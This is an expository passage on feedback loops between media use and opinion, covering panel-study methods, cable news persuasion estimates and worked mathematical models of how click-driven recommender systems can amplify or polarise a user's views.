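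The standard model can also miss real effects. When the researchers set the cross-effects at 0.15 and 0.10 and kept everyone's baseline steady, it detected the smaller effect in only 10 per cent of data sets. To represent a positive feedback loop in further data sets, they used the same cross-effects and added rising baselines separately. So even with a perfect estimate of the cross-effects, b and c, a researcher could not tell from them whether a person was spiralling upwards or holding steady.

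The Swedish results also depended on how the model handled baselines.

| How the model treats each student's usual level | Effect of news use on later interest | Effect of interest on later news use |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out (standard cross-lagged model) | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Controls for it without specifying a trend | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Assumes it stays constant (random intercepts) | 0.02, not significant | 0.08 |
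| Allows it to rise or fall steadily | 0.06, not significant | 0.07 |

The last model fitted the data well, and Thomas and colleagues concluded that interest and news use had grown in parallel, with interest affecting news use but not the other way round. But the evidence against a media effect is weak. The estimate of 0.06 (standard error 0.03) is just short of significance, and another defensible model showed effects in both directions.

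The same separation changed the conclusion of a 2018 study of media multitasking by Susanne Baumgartner and colleagues. Adolescents who multitasked more than others also had more attention problems. But the researchers did not find that attention problems followed when an adolescent multitasked more than usual, or that more multitasking followed when an adolescent had more attention problems than usual.

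The random-intercept model is the better test of whether a loop is operating during a survey, but it cannot rule out that one operated earlier. If Erik became keen on politics through a spiral between the ages of eight and twelve, a survey that starts at 13 will record the result as part of his baseline. The model will then detect no spiral, because it separates out that baseline and tests only for new departures from it.

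### Trust in the news

Tsfati, Vliegenthart and colleagues (2025), in *An asymmetrical reinforcing spiral*, asked whether people use mainstream news because they trust it, or come to trust it because they use it. They surveyed 3,540 people four times and used models that separate each person's baseline from changes over time. Trust seemed to help people maintain their existing news habits. There was limited evidence that using news gradually raised trust in an upward spiral, and the increases were inconsistent.

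Using right-wing alternative media lowered trust in mainstream media more consistently, and in some cases the effect was robust. A person can therefore be in two feedback loops at once, one supporting trust in mainstream news and another lowering it. The results for mainstream media fit Slater's expectation that most adults stay near a steady level, and give little support to the idea that trust and use quickly drive each other upwards.

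### Stability and decay

Long uses the reinforcing spirals model to explain how communication can cause such steadiness. For example, a partisan programme slightly strengthens a viewer's political identity, and other influences weaken it before the next episode.

But few researchers would expect a conservative who watches one partisan programme a week and otherwise ignores politics to become more extreme with every episode, even though it is hard to name any opposing influence that would prevent this. Long therefore adds decay to the model. He proposes that identities and attitudes weaken unless people do something to affirm them, and that stronger identities may weaken faster, much as a hot object loses heat faster than a warm one.

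If the viewer's identity loses 10 per cent of its strength each week and the programme adds 0.5 points, its strength will settle at 5 points, where the weekly loss equals the gain. From 6 points it would fall to 5.9 after a week, and from 4 it would rise to 4.1. If the viewer stopped watching, the strength would decline towards zero.

Long's proposal answers an objection to Slater's model that media use is too stable to cause anything. In the example, the viewer's habit never varies but still affects the strength of the identity every week. Annual surveys would miss these small changes, so Long recommends at least ten measurements taken days or weeks apart. Long presents decay as an untested idea. Researchers could also test it by asking some viewers to stop watching. If their identities weakened compared with those of similar viewers who carried on, that would be good evidence for decay.

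Friends and elections can also determine whether a spiral settles. In *Dynamic Spirals Put to Test*, Song and Boomgaarden (2017) used an agent-based model, in which many simulated people each follow simple rules. These agents chose media, changed their attitudes and talked to one another over a longer period than a typical survey or experiment covers. In the model, discussion networks, together with the election context, altered how strongly media choice and attitudes affected each other. The simulation shows that Slater's outside influences can work as he described, but not how strong they are in real life, because the researchers chose the agents' rules.

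### People who respond differently

The average effect in a panel may be far from the effect on most people in it. If media have an effect of 0.20 on one person in ten and no effect on the others, the average is 0.02, which looks negligible. In 2013 Patti Valkenburg and Jochen Peter based their differential susceptibility to media effects model on such differences between people.

They divide susceptibility into three kinds. Dispositional susceptibility comes from temperament, personality, existing attitudes and similar traits. Developmental susceptibility depends on age and stage of life, and social susceptibility on family, friends and wider surroundings. Each kind can affect what people choose to watch and how they respond to it. An anxious viewer may avoid a documentary about a reactor accident, or may seek it out and find it more frightening than other viewers do.

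Valkenburg and Peter also hold that media effects are indirect. A programme first affects how a person responds while watching, including their attention, emotion and physical arousal, and these responses lead to any later change. Two people who watch the same documentary may therefore be affected very differently.

They also claim that media effects are transactional, meaning that the outcomes of media use also affect its causes. If reports about accidents make Ana more anxious, she may look for more of them. She may also react more strongly to the next one, because she has become more susceptible. The cross-lagged equations use the same fixed b for everyone, but in Valkenburg and Peter's model b would have to vary from person to person and could rise or fall as a result of earlier exposure.

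In 2021 Valkenburg and several colleagues reported direct evidence that responses vary between people. They questioned 387 adolescents up to six times a day for three weeks about their social media use and self-esteem, and estimated the effect of use on self-esteem separately for each adolescent. The effect was very small or absent for 88 per cent, positive for 4 per cent and negative for 8 per cent. The study did not test the transactional claim, because it did not examine whether a fall in self-esteem changed an adolescent's later media use or susceptibility.

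### Cable news as a loop across a market

A feedback loop can also form between a media company and millions of customers. Viewers choose channels that suit their politics, the channels may persuade them, and managers may change a channel's slant to keep or attract viewers. In *Bias in Cable News*, Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) estimated the first two of these links for American cable news between 2000 and 2008.

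Conservatives watch more Fox News, so a simple comparison of viewers and non-viewers would mix persuasion with selection. Martin and Yurukoglu separated the two by using accidental differences in the channel's number. When Fox News and its rival MSNBC started in the 1990s, cable companies often numbered new channels in the order they added them, so Fox News might be channel 25 in one town and 65 in another. People watch low-numbered channels more, partly because they come across them sooner when looking for something to watch.

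If channel numbers did not follow local politics, the researchers could use the extra viewing in towns where Fox News had a low number to measure how watching it affects votes. They found that its number on cable was unrelated to how Republican an area had been in 1996, effectively before the channel arrived. The cable number also didn't predict how much satellite subscribers in the same area watched Fox News. Satellite companies used a single national line-up, so a difference among their subscribers would have suggested that cable companies were responding to local tastes.

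A typical difference in channel number (one standard deviation) changed Fox News viewing by about 2.5 minutes a week. Those extra minutes raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.3 percentage points among the people whose viewing changed. At that rate, an extra hour a week would raise it by about 7 points. For MSNBC, the estimated effect was close to zero and imprecise. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Yurukoglu stressed that the channel number is only a way of measuring the effect, and that the small changes imply a large effect across the whole audience. Extending the result to the whole audience requires some caution, because people whose viewing depends on a channel number probably have weaker political attachments than regular viewers and so may be easier to persuade.

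Martin and Yurukoglu then built both links into a model of viewers' political positions. If r is a viewer's position on a left–right scale, s the position of a channel and T the hours watched each week, the viewer's position a year later is

r(t+1) = [r(t) + ρ·T·s] ÷ (1 + ρ·T) + random change

When a viewer watches several channels, the equation adds up their effects. The estimate of ρ was 0.052, so watching a channel for an hour a week for a year moves a viewer about 5 per cent of the way towards its politics. A second parameter measures how much viewers dislike a channel whose politics are far from their own. It implies that a viewer whose politics matched Fox News's in 2008 was about 45 per cent more likely to watch Fox News than MSNBC. Because both parameters are positive, they create a reinforcing loop in which watching a channel moves viewers towards its politics and makes them more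 likely to watch it again.

The researchers simulated 10,000 viewers over ten years. An index of political polarisation rose from 0.279 to 0.286, or about 2.5 per cent, and the single peak in the distribution of views began to split in two. When the researchers removed viewers' taste for like-minded news, the index reached only 0.282 and the distribution kept roughly one peak. In that version, viewers from across the spectrum watched the same channels, and the public as a whole moved to the right.

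Martin and Yurukoglu noted that the simulated rise was similar to the increase in polarisation they measured among the American public, and concluded that cable news could account for all of that increase. But the measured increase was so small that their margin of error included no change, which weakens the comparison. Polarisation in the House of Representatives grew more than ten times as fast as among the public, and far more than anything in the simulation.

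A channel that moves many people in the same direction can have a large effect on elections even if its effect on polarisation is modest. The model implies that without Fox News on cable, the Republican share of the presidential vote would have been 0.46 points lower in 2000, 3.59 points lower in 2004 and 6.34 points lower in 2008. The channel's audience roughly doubled over this period, and its coverage became more conservative. The 2000 figure is close to what other researchers found by comparing towns with and without Fox News. The later figures depend more heavily on the model's assumptions, including that viewers never react against a channel by shifting their views away from its position.

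The link from viewers back to the channels is less certain. Martin and Yurukoglu measured each channel's slant by comparing its transcripts with the phrases that Republicans and Democrats used in Congress, and they held these slants fixed in the ten-year simulation. MSNBC did change as a market loop would suggest. Its coverage resembled CNN's until about 2006, when it adopted a more liberal format as a business strategy. Fox News fits less well, because Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that it would have attracted its largest audience with a much more centrist slant, and that its actual slant was closer to the one that would give it the most influence over elections.

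The evidence from newspapers is stronger. In 2010, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that readers' preferences accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in slant among American daily papers, while the owner's identity accounted for far less.

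## A model of one user and one recommender, worked through

Unlike a cable channel, a recommender system can respond to each person's clicks. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2019) models this exchange for a single reader of a news aggregator, a service that collects articles from many outlets. Its model was one of the first in which both the recommender and the user's opinion change, and it is simple enough to solve largely by hand.

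### How the reader changes

The reader has an opinion, o, on one issue. Suppose the reader is Ana and the issue is the nuclear plant proposed near her home. An opinion of 1 means complete opposition to the plant, −1 means complete support and 0 means neutrality. Each article takes a side, p, which is +1 if it argues against the plant and −1 if it argues for it. After each article, her opinion becomes

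o(t+1) = α·o₀ + β·o(t) + γ·p(t)

Here o₀ is her initial opinion. The weights α, β and γ, which add up to 1, set the influence of her initial opinion, her current opinion and the new article, respectively. In their first simulations, Rossi and colleagues used α = 0.15, β = 0.70 and γ = 0.15, with an initial opinion of 0.30, which for Ana is mild opposition. An article against the plant would move her from 0.30 to 0.405, and one in favour would move her to 0.105.

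The term α·o₀ keeps pulling Ana back towards the view she started with. It stands for beliefs she formed through earlier experience or took from people she trusts. Rossi and colleagues based this part on the Friedkin–Johnsen model of 1990, in which people influence one another but stay partly attached to their first opinions. According to *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, extensive empirical studies support that model. Rossi and colleagues justify the weighted average by pointing to experiments in which people's opinions moved closer together after discussion in person or online. Assuming that people respond to a stream of articles as they respond to each other goes beyond those experiments.

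Articles have only two possible positions because the model is meant for issues on which news outlets take partisan sides.

Ana also decides whether to click. The probability is

P(click) = ½ + ½·o·p

At an opinion of 0.30, she clicks on an article against the plant with probability 0.65 and on one in favour with probability 0.35. A neutral reader clicks on half of the articles on each side, and a complete opponent of the plant clicks on every article against it. The formula represents confirmation bias, people's tendency to seek out and favour evidence for what they already believe.

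In this model, every article moves Ana's opinion, including those she doesn't open. Rossi and colleagues give two reasons for assuming that a headline is enough. First, psychologists have found that people often change their minds based on very little information and superficial judgements. Second, the assumption isolates the recommender's influence. Ana absorbs both sides equally, so her confirmation bias can affect her opinion only through how the recommender responds to her clicks. If she absorbed only the articles she opened, she would absorb more from her own side even with a random feed.

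Rossi and colleagues call this assumption conservative because, they argue, the bias in Ana's opinion could only be stronger if she had to read an article to be influenced. But fewer articles would then influence her. Suppose that when she doesn't open an article, the weight it would have had, γ, goes to her current opinion instead. With the same numbers, the most extreme opinion the recommender could lead her to would be about 0.59, compared with 0.60 when headlines are enough. So the assumption may make little difference here, but it isn't clearly conservative.

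### How the recommender chooses

The recommender can't observe Ana's opinion. For each side, it records how many articles it has shown her and how many she has clicked. It starts by showing one article from each side, in random order. It then picks each article from the side with the higher click rate with probability 1−ε, and from the other side with probability ε. If the rates are equal, it chooses a side at random. Rossi and colleagues usually set ε at 0.05, so about one article in twenty comes from the side with the lower click rate.

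The recommender sends those occasional articles because Ana's interests may change, and it would not find out if it never tried the other side. Computer scientists call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler facing two slot machines has to divide their coins between the one that has paid better so far and the one that might pay better in future. In slides for a talk on the model, Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2022) point out that playing a slot machine doesn't change its odds, whereas Ana's chance of clicking depends on her opinion, which depends on the articles she has already received.

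### Where Ana's opinion settles

Suppose articles against the plant take the lead in clicks and keep it. They make up 95 per cent of Ana's feed, so the average value of p is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, or 1−2ε in general. Once her average opinion has stopped changing, it is the same before and after each step:

o = α·o₀ + β·o + γ(1−2ε)

Since the weights add up to 1, subtracting β·o from both sides leaves (α+γ)·o on the left. Her long-run opinion is therefore

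o = [α·o₀ + γ(1−2ε)] ÷ (α+γ)

If articles in favour of the plant lead instead, the average value of p is −0.90 and the plus sign becomes a minus. If the recommender chooses at random, ε is 0.5 and the second term is zero.

| Ana's feed | Average value of p | Long-run opinion | Share of articles clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Articles against the plant lead | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
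| Articles for the plant lead | −0.90 | −0.30 | 0.635 |

When Ana's opinion is 0.60, she clicks on 80 per cent of the articles against the plant and 20 per cent of those in favour. Since 95 per cent of her feed is against it, her overall click rate is 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.77. A random feed has equal numbers of articles on each side, so her extra clicks on the side she prefers are offset by fewer clicks on the other, and she clicks on half of the articles.

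The same recommender can thus double Ana's initial opposition or turn it into equally mild support. The random feed halves her opposition, because its balanced mix of articles pulls her towards neutrality. Compared with the random feed, the recommender shifts her opinion by 0.45 in one direction or the other.

These are averages, and her opinion keeps moving around them. During a run of articles against the plant it climbs towards 0.65. A single article in favour then takes it down to 0.35, and it starts to climb again. Rossi and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each of 21 initial opinions, and the average opinions from these simulations clustered around the two values the formulas predict.

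In most of their simulations, users ended up further from neutral than they began. With Ana's weights, any user who starts between 0 and 0.9, and whose own side takes the lead, becomes more extreme. Someone who starts at 0.95 becomes slightly less extreme, ending at 0.925, because one article in twenty still takes the other side.

### Three zones and an early lead

A side can keep its lead only if its articles go on earning the higher proportion of clicks. Articles against the plant do so only if the feed they dominate gives Ana a long-run opinion above zero. From the formula, this requires

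o₀ > −(γ/α)(1−2ε)

By the same reasoning, articles in favour can keep the lead only if o₀ is below (γ/α)(1−2ε). The two limits, which are −0.9 and 0.9 with Ana's weights, divide initial opinions into three zones. A user who starts below −0.9 will end up with a feed that mostly supports the plant, and one who starts above 0.9 with a feed that mostly opposes it. If the user starts between the limits, either kind of feed can last.

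The middle zone is so wide because Ana gives a new article as much weight as her initial opinion. When Rossi and colleagues raised α to 0.20 and lowered γ to 0.10, the limits moved to −0.45 and 0.45, and their simulations matched these zones closely.

Within the middle zone, the outcome depends partly on luck. After the first two articles, there is about a 41 per cent chance that Ana has clicked only on the one against the plant, and a 13 per cent chance that she has clicked only on the one in favour. Otherwise the sides are tied. An early lead can be lost, as in one simulation where one side's articles dominated at first and the other side's then took over. But each article from the leading side moves her opinion towards that side, which makes her more likely to click on the next one.

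Suppose articles in favour of the plant keep their lead and Ana's opinion settles at −0.30. She now clicks on 65 per cent of the articles in favour and 35 per cent of those against, so the click records correctly show which side she prefers. But if the recommender had built up her original opposition instead, she would click on 77 per cent of all the articles it showed her, rather than 63.5 per cent. Its occasional tests don't reveal this, because her response to a single article against the plant reflects only her present opinion. To reach the higher rate, the recommender would have to show her many such articles while she was still clicking on them less often than on those in favour.

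This dependence on luck also makes averages misleading. If a thousand neutral users had Ana's weights, about half would end up at 0.45 and half at −0.45, so their average opinion would be close to zero, as it would be with a random feed. Rossi and colleagues therefore calculate the two outcomes separately.

Even the full range of opinions in a population can look unchanged when individuals have moved a long way. *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan, 2023) extended the model to many users and to articles with any position on a scale. In one special case, the recommender picks a position at random for each user and shows it to them repeatedly. If the positions on offer are as varied as the users' initial opinions, and the anchor is negligible, each user ends up with the position they were shown, but the population has the same spread of opinions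 as before. A survey would have to follow the same people to detect these large individual changes, because polls of different people before and after would find the same spread. This recommender never reacts to the user, so the changes don't come from feedback. But Lanzetti and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations of recommenders that react but rarely try anything new.

### Why more clicks go with more extreme opinions

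Nothing in the recommender's rule refers to making Ana more extreme, but extreme opinions are good for its click rate. A neutral user clicks on half of the articles whatever their side, so the recommender gains nothing by choosing between them. As her opinion moves away from zero, her clicks depend more on which side an article takes, and choosing the right side brings a larger reward. When the feed favours her present side, the long-run click rate is

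click rate = ½ + ½(1−2ε) × |o|

where |o| is the distance of her long-run opinion from zero.

The designer can weaken the effect by raising ε, which makes the feed more random. At ε = 0.25, Ana settles at 0.40 or −0.10, and the click rate falls to 0.60 or 0.525 respectively. Above ε = 0.35, articles in favour of the plant can no longer keep the lead, so Ana can't end up on the opposite side from where she started. At ε = 0.40, she settles at 0.25, but her click rate is 0.525, barely higher than with a random feed.

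A designer can't avoid this trade-off by adjusting ε alone. Rossi and colleagues show that, whatever the value of ε, the gain in clicks over a random feed depends on how far the recommender has shifted the user's opinion and on the user's own characteristics. For users with Ana's weights who start out neutral, a shift of size D produces a gain of D². A shift of 0.45 therefore produces roughly 20 extra clicks per 100 articles, and a shift of 0.10 produces one.

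De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, found the same trade-off in a simpler model, with 100 simulated users over 30 steps. They describe randomness as a crude remedy, since a random article may not interest the user. A better system could look for articles that offer a different viewpoint but otherwise suit the user's tastes, such as in subject or style. This isn't possible in the model of Ana's feed, because its articles differ only in the side they take.

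The link between clicks and extremity also depends on people clicking on what they agree with. As De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge, offence can drive engagement too. If Ana clicked mainly on articles that made her angry, the recommender would show her more arguments for the plant. If those arguments still persuaded her as the model assumes, they would pull her back towards neutrality, and the loop would correct itself. If they only made her angrier, her opposition could grow even as her clicks looked like interest in the other side.

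### Loop gain

The recommender in this model responds only to which side is ahead. If Ana's opinion rose from 0.60 to 0.65, articles against the plant would still make up 95 per cent of her feed. To see how a loop responds to small changes, it helps to replace this rule with a smoother one. The following version is an illustration and does not come from Rossi and colleagues. Suppose the average position of the articles in Ana's feed is proportional to her current opinion:

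average p = k·o

With k = 0.9 and an opinion of 0.30, the average position is 0.27, which means that about 64 per cent of her articles are against the plant. Putting k·o in place of p in the rule for Ana's opinion, and solving as before, gives

o = [α/(α+γ)]·o₀ ÷ (1−G), where G = γk/(α+γ)

G is the loop gain, the share of a small change in the user state that returns after one pass round the loop. With Ana's weights and k = 0.9, G is 0.45. The numerator is 0.15, her long-run opinion with a balanced feed. Dividing it by 1 − G, or 0.55, gives about 0.27, so the responsive feed preserves most of her opposition, which a balanced feed would have halved.

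To follow the change round the loop, suppose Ana makes friends with a neighbour who opposes the plant, and that the friendship would raise her long-run opinion by 0.10 if her feed stayed the same. The recommender responds by shifting the average position of her articles by 0.09. That shift raises her opinion by half as much, or 0.045, since γ/(α+γ) is one half. Her feed shifts again in response, which adds another 0.020, and then 0.009. These additions shrink quickly, and the total is

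0.10 × (1 + G + G² + G³ + …) = 0.10 ÷ (1−G) ≈ 0.18

The factor 1/(1−G) is the amplification. Climate scientists use the same formula to calculate, for example, the extra warming that occurs because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat. Roe (2009), in *Feedbacks, Timescales, and Seeing Red*, calls G the "feedback factor" and uses "gain" for the amplification, so comparing fields requires care with these terms.

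| Loop gain (G) | Final effect of a lasting change that would be 0.10 without feedback |
|---|---|
| −0.45 | 0.07 |
| 0.05 | 0.105 |
| 0.20 | 0.125 |
| 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 |

A small loop gain adds little, but the effect grows steeply as G approaches 1. If Ana's feed leaned against her opinion, the loop gain would be negative and the final effect would be smaller. With any loop gain between 0 and 1, the effect is larger than it would be without feedback but still settles, so reinforcing feedback does not necessarily lead to runaway growth, as Roe stresses. With Ana's weights, G would reach 1 only if k reached 2, meaning that the feed leaned twice as far as she did. The formula would then no longer apply, and her opinion would keep moving until something else stopped it, such as the feed running out of articles from the other side to remove.

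When several loops act on the same person, as they can, their loop gains add but their amplifications don't. In an example of Roe's, one feedback alone would multiply a change by 1.5 and another alone would multiply it by 2. Their loop gains are one third and one half, which sum to five sixths, so together they multiply the change by 6. If Ana's conversations with her friends also responded to her opinion, a modest loop through her feed could matter more than it would alone.

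### What a study with a fixed feed would miss

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much a series of documentaries about reactor accidents would change Ana's opinion. To make a fair comparison, the researcher gives everyone in the study the same balanced feed throughout, and finds that the documentaries raise opposition to the plant by 0.10. This correctly measures their effect when the feed can't respond. On a responsive feed with a loop gain of 0.45, the same documentaries would eventually raise opposition by about 0.18.

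The study would miss 45 per cent of the total effect. The share missed always equals G in this linear version of the model. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder's experiments with edited television news also held exposure fixed. That suited broadcast news but would be less suitable for predicting what happens on a personalised feed.

A study that lets the feed respond can still miss part of the effect if it ends too soon. With a fixed feed, Ana's opinion covers half the remaining distance to its long-run value in about two articles. With a loop gain of 0.45, it takes about four, because the feed and her opinion keep adjusting to each other. Roe describes the same link between strong feedback and slow response in physical systems.

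But if the loop gain is small, holding the feed fixed does little harm. With a gain of 0.05, the full effect of the documentaries would be 0.105, and very few experiments could distinguish that from 0.10. Evidence from Swedish teenagers suggests a loop about this weak. In the cross-lagged equations for news use and political interest, the loop gain is b × c ÷ [(1−a)(1−d)], which is about 0.05 with Thomas and colleagues' standard estimates. Feedback would therefore make a lasting change in interest only about 5 per cent larger. Those teenagers were choosing their own news sources, so the figure doesn't show how strong the loop is when a recommender is also responding to them.

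A loop gain also depends on what the researcher counts as the response without feedback. The example compares against a feed that stays the same while Ana's friends and other reading carry on as usual. If those also respond to her opinion, the 0.10 already includes their influence. Another study might hold her friends' behaviour fixed as well and obtain a different loop gain for the same feed. Roe warns that researchers can't directly compare results with different starting points.

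### Limits of the model

The model covers one issue, on which each article takes one of two opposing positions. There are no neutral articles, so the recommender can balance a feed only by alternating between opposing ones. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics* describes a larger simulation with many users, more positions, likes and dislikes, and a measure of how long people watch. In that simulation, including neutral content reduced polarisation when there were few positions to choose from. Populations that began near neutral were more likely to polarise than those that were already divided.

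The recommender is also Ana's only source of new information. She doesn't talk to her neighbours or read a newspaper, and the anchor stands for everything else that keeps her opinion in place. Rossi and colleagues acknowledge that real opinions also respond to social contact, and that real recommenders use data from other people with similar interests. In *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, Mariano and Frasca (2026) add a social network and several related topics, so a change in a user's opinion on one topic can affect their friends and their other opinions. They also show that if a designer rewards engagement without penalising polarisation and other side effects strongly enough, the recommendations that score best can make opinions unstable.

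The model's most serious limit is that Rossi and colleagues did not estimate the weights from real people. With Ana's weights, a single headline moves her 15 per cent of the way from her initial opinion to the article's position. Martin and Yurukoglu estimated a shift of only about 5 per cent from watching an hour of cable news a week for a year. Even allowing for differences between the two models, it is hard to believe that one headline has three times the effect of a year of viewing.

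If both weights were a hundred times smaller, Ana's opinion would respond more slowly but could still settle at 0.60 or −0.30, because the long-run values depend on the ratio of γ to α. Her opinion would stay close to 0.30 for many more articles, which would give the recommender time to learn that she mildly opposed the plant before it changed her mind. Early luck would then probably matter much less, and fewer users would end up on the opposite side from where they began. The model's prediction that a recommender strengthens existing views is therefore more secure than its prediction that a recommender can reverse them.

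If γ were small compared with α, both effects would be small. With α = 0.15 and γ = 0.015, a recommender would move Ana only about 0.08 away from her opinion under a random feed. To find the real ratio, researchers would need to measure the same people's opinions repeatedly, record what the recommender showed them and what they clicked on, and randomly vary some recommendations. In their 2022 slides, Rossi and colleagues call the model "conceptual" and say that good data on the whole loop are scarce. In 2026, De Pasquale and colleagues still list the shortage of tested models and long-run data among the field's main problems.

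## Why some loops grow without limit and others settle

In the model of Ana's feed, her opinion settles because her initial view keeps pulling her back. In the linear version, removing that anchor would double the loop gain from 0.45 to 0.9. Other researchers have built models without this anchor, or with something else in its place, and reached very different conclusions about similar feeds, mostly because they make different assumptions about how people change.

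### Interest with no anchor

Jiang and colleagues model a user's interest in each item separately. An item can be one video or a whole category, such as videos about reactor accidents. Interest, μ, can be any number, with 0 meaning indifference, and in their simulations it determines the chance of a click:

P(click) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−μ))

Each time the item appears, interest rises by a fixed amount δ if the user clicks and falls by δ if not.

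Suppose Ana's interest in accident videos is 0.5 and δ is 0.01. She clicks 62 per cent of the time, so each accident video she is shown raises her interest by 0.0024 on average. When her interest reaches 3, she clicks 95 per cent of the time and the average rise is 0.009. After she has been shown about 500 of these videos, her interest would be near 3.7 and she would click on almost every one. If she had started at −0.5, her interest would have fallen by about as much and she would ignore almost all of them.

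Jiang and colleagues call this degeneracy and define two forms of it. Interest is weakly degenerate if it keeps reaching new distances from its starting point, however large, even if it comes back in between. It is strongly degenerate if it moves arbitrarily far away and stays away. In symbols, with probability 1,

weak: lim sup |μ(t) − μ(0)| = ∞

strong: lim |μ(t) − μ(0)| = ∞

The first theorem concerns an item that keeps appearing forever. Suppose interest can always rise further when it is at or above some level, and can always fall further when it is at or below that same level. Then, given a technical condition on the size of the steps, interest is weakly degenerate, because a long enough run of moves in one direction will take it outside any given range, and such a run eventually happens if the item never stops appearing.

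The second theorem adds two conditions. No single step can exceed a fixed size, and the average step must point outwards at both extremes:

average step > ε when μ is very high, and < −ε when μ is very low

for some fixed ε above zero. Interest is then strongly degenerate. The steady outward push eventually outweighs chance, and each time interest gets far enough out, it has a better than even chance of never returning.

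The first theorem is weaker than it sounds, because it also covers rules that pull interest back. If δ is −0.01, a click lowers interest, as it might with a joke that is funny once, and interest heads back towards zero from either side. The theorem still applies because an extraordinary run of luck remains possible, but it would take more than a billion billion appearances, on average, for interest to get from 0 to 1, so for practical purposes this user is in balance. Only the second theorem rules out a balance, and it applies only if people with extreme interest keep becoming more extreme.

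Jiang and colleagues drew δ at random between −0.01 and 0.01, so their own simulations include self-correcting items. Their claim that interest in every item goes to plus or minus infinity is therefore true only for items with a positive δ.

They also analyse a simpler rule without chance:

μ(t+1) = (1+k)·μ(t) + b

If k is positive, interest grows exponentially unless it starts exactly at the balance point. If k is between −2 and 0, as in the anchored model, interest settles at −b/k. When Ana's feed contains only articles against the plant, k is −0.3 and her opinion settles at 0.65. With the same feed and a positive k, it would grow without limit.

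### What the recommender can change

A recommender can still affect how fast interest moves. Jiang and colleagues simulated five of them, each choosing five items out of 100 at every step for 5,000 steps. From fastest degeneracy to slowest, they were:

- **Optimal Oracle**, which knows δ for every item and picks the five highest.
- **Oracle**, which knows the user's current interests exactly and picks the five strongest.
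- **Thompson sampling**, which keeps a range of plausible click rates for each item, draws one value from each range, and picks the highest.
- **Upper confidence bound**, which gives a bonus to items it has rarely tried and starts with those it has never tried.
- **Random**, which ignores the user's responses.

Under every recommender except the random one, both the feed and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to five items.

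Accurate prediction speeds up degeneracy because the system can repeat the user's favourites immediately, without spending turns finding them, and the resulting clicks strengthen the user's interest in them. Perfect knowledge of Ana's present interests does not produce the fastest degeneracy, because the Oracle can keep showing her first five favourites when her interest in other items would grow faster. The Optimal Oracle avoids this by choosing the items that will change her interests fastest, which also brings the most clicks in the long run.

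A little randomness made the Oracle's users degenerate faster because it occasionally uncovered an item with a higher δ, but larger amounts slowed the process. Even the random recommender only delayed degeneration, because it still showed each item about once every twenty turns, indefinitely.

With a fixed stock of items, at least one has to keep reappearing, so Jiang and colleagues let the stock grow. The fastest rate they tried added five new items per step, as many as the feed displayed. Thompson sampling needed this rate to stop degeneracy, while the random and upper-confidence recommenders did so with slower growth. Neither Oracle recommender stopped it at any growth rate they tried, because both could keep showing old items instead of new ones.

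This remedy assumes that items are independent. In the model, the previous hundred accident videos have no effect on Ana's interest in a new one. If "item" instead means the whole category, her interest carries over from one video to the next, but a platform can't create five new categories every time she refreshes her feed.

### When liking runs ahead of the forecast

*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) drops the assumption of independence. Its recommender uses matrix factorisation, a common method that describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to get a score, s. It converts s into a predicted chance of a like, using the same curve as Jiang and colleagues, and favours items with higher scores. When Ana likes one accident video, her list changes,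 and so do her scores for similar videos.

The user's true chance of liking an item differs slightly from the prediction:

true chance = predicted chance + γ·a(s)·r(s), where r(s) = 2.33·s·e^(−s²)

Here γ is the user's sensitivity, and a(s) keeps the result between 0 and 1. With a sensitivity of 0.5 and a score of 0.5, the system predicts a 62 per cent chance that Ana will like an item, but the true chance is 79 per cent. Because its forecast was too low, the system raises the score. The true chance then rises above the new forecast, so the system raises the score again. When the score is negative, the same process drives her chance of liking an item down. The gap between the forecast and the true chance shrinks as opinions become firm, and at a score of 2 it is only half a percentage point.

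Kalimeris and colleagues prove that this exchange has a single resting point, provided the items vary in every dimension the system uses. At that point, every number in the system's list for the user is zero, and the system predicts a 50 per cent chance for every item. From any other starting point, the numbers in the user's list grow in overall size at every step. In simulations with artificial items and with real ratings of films and songs, predicted chances moved towards 0 or 100 per cent.

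They also simulated a platform where 1 per cent of the items were problematic and the user was already inclined to like them. The system recommended these items more and more often, even when their share was only 0.1 per cent. Ordinary items with similar features led the system to them.

A quantity can grow at every step and still stay below a limit. The sequence 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, for example, never reaches 2. In this model, growth also becomes extremely slow. At a score of 3, the gap between true liking and forecast is about 0.002 percentage points.

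A more serious problem is the direction of cause and effect. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) object that the system's estimate of the user directly determines what the user truly prefers. The formula implies that if engineers set Ana's scores to zero, she would immediately become indifferent to everything. The model shows how a system could keep updating its forecasts for a user whose tastes stay slightly ahead of them, but it does not explain well why her tastes would stay ahead.

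### Preferences that turn

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a preference as an arrow of fixed length, so it can turn but cannot grow. Each item is also an arrow. The user likes an item if the angle between the two arrows is less than 90 degrees and dislikes it if the angle is greater. If p is the preference and q is the item, the update is

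p(t+1) = p(t) + η·(p(t)·q)·q, rescaled to the original length

The product p(t)·q is positive for a liked item, which turns the preference towards it, and negative for a disliked item, which turns the preference away.

If the feed repeats one item, the angle θ follows a simple rule:

tan θ(t+1) = tan θ(t) ÷ (1+η)

With η at 0.1, a user who starts 60 degrees from the item is 34 degrees away after ten appearances and 6 degrees away after thirty. A user who starts 120 degrees away is 174 degrees away after thirty. The same feed has left these two users with nearly opposite preferences. Earlier researchers had used the same rule to show that mass media could split an audience into two camps without personalisation.

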